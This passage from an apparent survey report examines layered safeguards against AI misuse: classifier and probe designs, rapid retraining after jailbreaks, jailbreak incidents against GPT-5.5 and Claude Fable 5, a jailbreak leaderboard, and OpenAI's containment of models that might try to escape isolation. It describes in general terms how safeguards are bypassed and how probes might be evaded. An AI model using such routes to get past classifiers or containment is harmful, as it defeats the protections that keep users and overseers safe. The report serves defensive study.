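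If the probe misses an exchange, the second classifier never checks it, a weakness that a simple stack of detectors avoids. The developers reduce this risk by setting the probe's threshold low, so that it sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier. The system then allows nearly all of that traffic.

In the human tests, a high-risk vulnerability was an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. The old design in this comparison is a newly trained version of the 2025 system.

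| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is lower compute overhead. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% on one of the company's larger models, compared with 23.7% for the original.

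The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours, and none found a universal jailbreak. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems tested also protected different models, and the questions and rewards changed between rounds. Reward programmes can also miss universal jailbreaks. No participant in the reward programme found one for the system with two classifiers in sequence, but outside experts did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

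Anthropic also describes an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from a different set of classifiers and a small sample. Compared with the old design in the table, refusals fell by about a third, and two of the intermediate systems had even lower refusal rates. The 0.05% was measured over a month of running the system alongside real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it includes any requests that should have been refused.

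Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker has less control over a model's internal representations than over its final output. That may be true of an attacker who can only send prompts. But in 2017 Carlini and Wagner evaded a detector on an image classifier's inner layers with access to the network, so the argument is weaker for a model whose weights are public.

Getting past the older classifiers often made the model less capable, which the table does not show. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% in one example and to 32.3% in another. The difference between the two suggests that attackers could find methods that weaken the model less.

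### Updating after a few observed attacks

A developer who cannot stop every new attack can try to stop it from working again. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this with six types of jailbreak and three language models, each behind a classifier that screened the input. For each type, the defender saw one or a few successful examples. Another language model then wrote up to 1,000 similar attacks, which the defender used to update the system.

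Peng and colleagues compared five kinds of update: writing text-matching rules, retraining the input classifier, training a simple classifier on numerical summaries of prompts, giving the input classifier examples of similar past attacks, and adding a protective instruction to each prompt. Retraining worked best. With one example of each type of attack, it cut the success rate of further attacks of the same type by a factor of more than 240, and that of unseen variants by a factor of more than 15. Text-matching rules also did well on the original attacks but considerably worse on the variants.

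Retraining without the generated examples left an average attack success rate of 12% across both kinds of test. Adding 1,000 examples per type reduced this to about 1.3%. Retraining barely increased refusals of harmless requests, but that result may be optimistic because the harmless requests used for training and testing came from the same public collection.

The variants were fixed in advance, so nobody tested the updated classifier against attackers who adapt to its answers. The method also assumes that the developer notices successful jailbreaks quickly. Peng and colleagues point out that rapid updating suits misuse that takes many exchanges, because the developer has time to react. It is much less suitable where a single answer could cause serious harm.

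Later evidence on the speed of updates comes from individual incidents. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. The Decoder reports that OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. The incident is therefore weak evidence that fast updates work.

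Claude Fable 5 is a better-documented case. Researchers at Amazon found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards, and on 12 June 2026 the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. The government lifted them on 30 June, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* gives 1 July as the start of redeployment. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The process took less than three weeks, but that includes the government's investigation, so it is a poor measure of how long the technical work took.

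The 99% figure covers only the technique in the report, which in Peng and colleagues' terms is a type of attack already seen. Unseen variants may succeed more often. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When this happens, users see a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extraordinarily strong.

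The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* adds that several less capable models could find the same software flaws. Developers need a way to decide which jailbreaks are urgent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, as Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes. It scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on how much capability an attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak applies, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The gain in capability matters most. If weaker models could find the same flaws, the Amazon finding would probably have scored low on capability gain. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the scale before then.

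### How well the layers hold now

Independent testers agree that the best safeguards have improved. Computer Weekly reported that the time testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. But every system tested could still be bypassed, and protection varied between companies, according to a December 2025 UK government summary of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

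The differences between companies were still very large in July 2026. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four leading models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) gives these results:

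| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | more than $14,200 |

FAR.AI built the attacks from publicly documented techniques and calls the standard behind its ranking "a floor, not a ceiling". The test shows that a developer can stop combinations of known attacks, and that two of the four developers had not. It cannot show how well Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would withstand an expert who spent weeks attacking one of them. Attackers refused by one model can also try another, so strong safeguards at two companies give limited protection overall.

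Fable 5's resistance comes partly from a wide safety margin. Anthropic set the classifiers to block borderline requests, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary is still far from the most dangerous material. This also affects legitimate users. Anthropic says Fable 5 still hands over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, Opus 5, and is not yet usable for professional biology research. The refusal rate in one profession can therefore be very high even when the average is as low as 0.05%. Anthropic plans to give trusted users wider access.

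Refusals may also rise as developers respond to new threats. In June 2026 Anthropic apologized for not telling users about restrictions on using Fable 5 to develop advanced language models, and made the restrictions visible. It told Fortune that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

By November 2026, developers were using layered safeguards against dangerous behaviour by models as well as misuse by users. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes changes since a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident convinced OpenAI not to rely on isolation alone to contain a capable model. The company now depends mainly on isolated computing environments and monitoring while it trains a model, when it is less sure how the model will behave. Once a model has wider access, its own training and the controls around it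 matter more. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out of the isolated environments, which tests the containment against attackers that improve along with the models.
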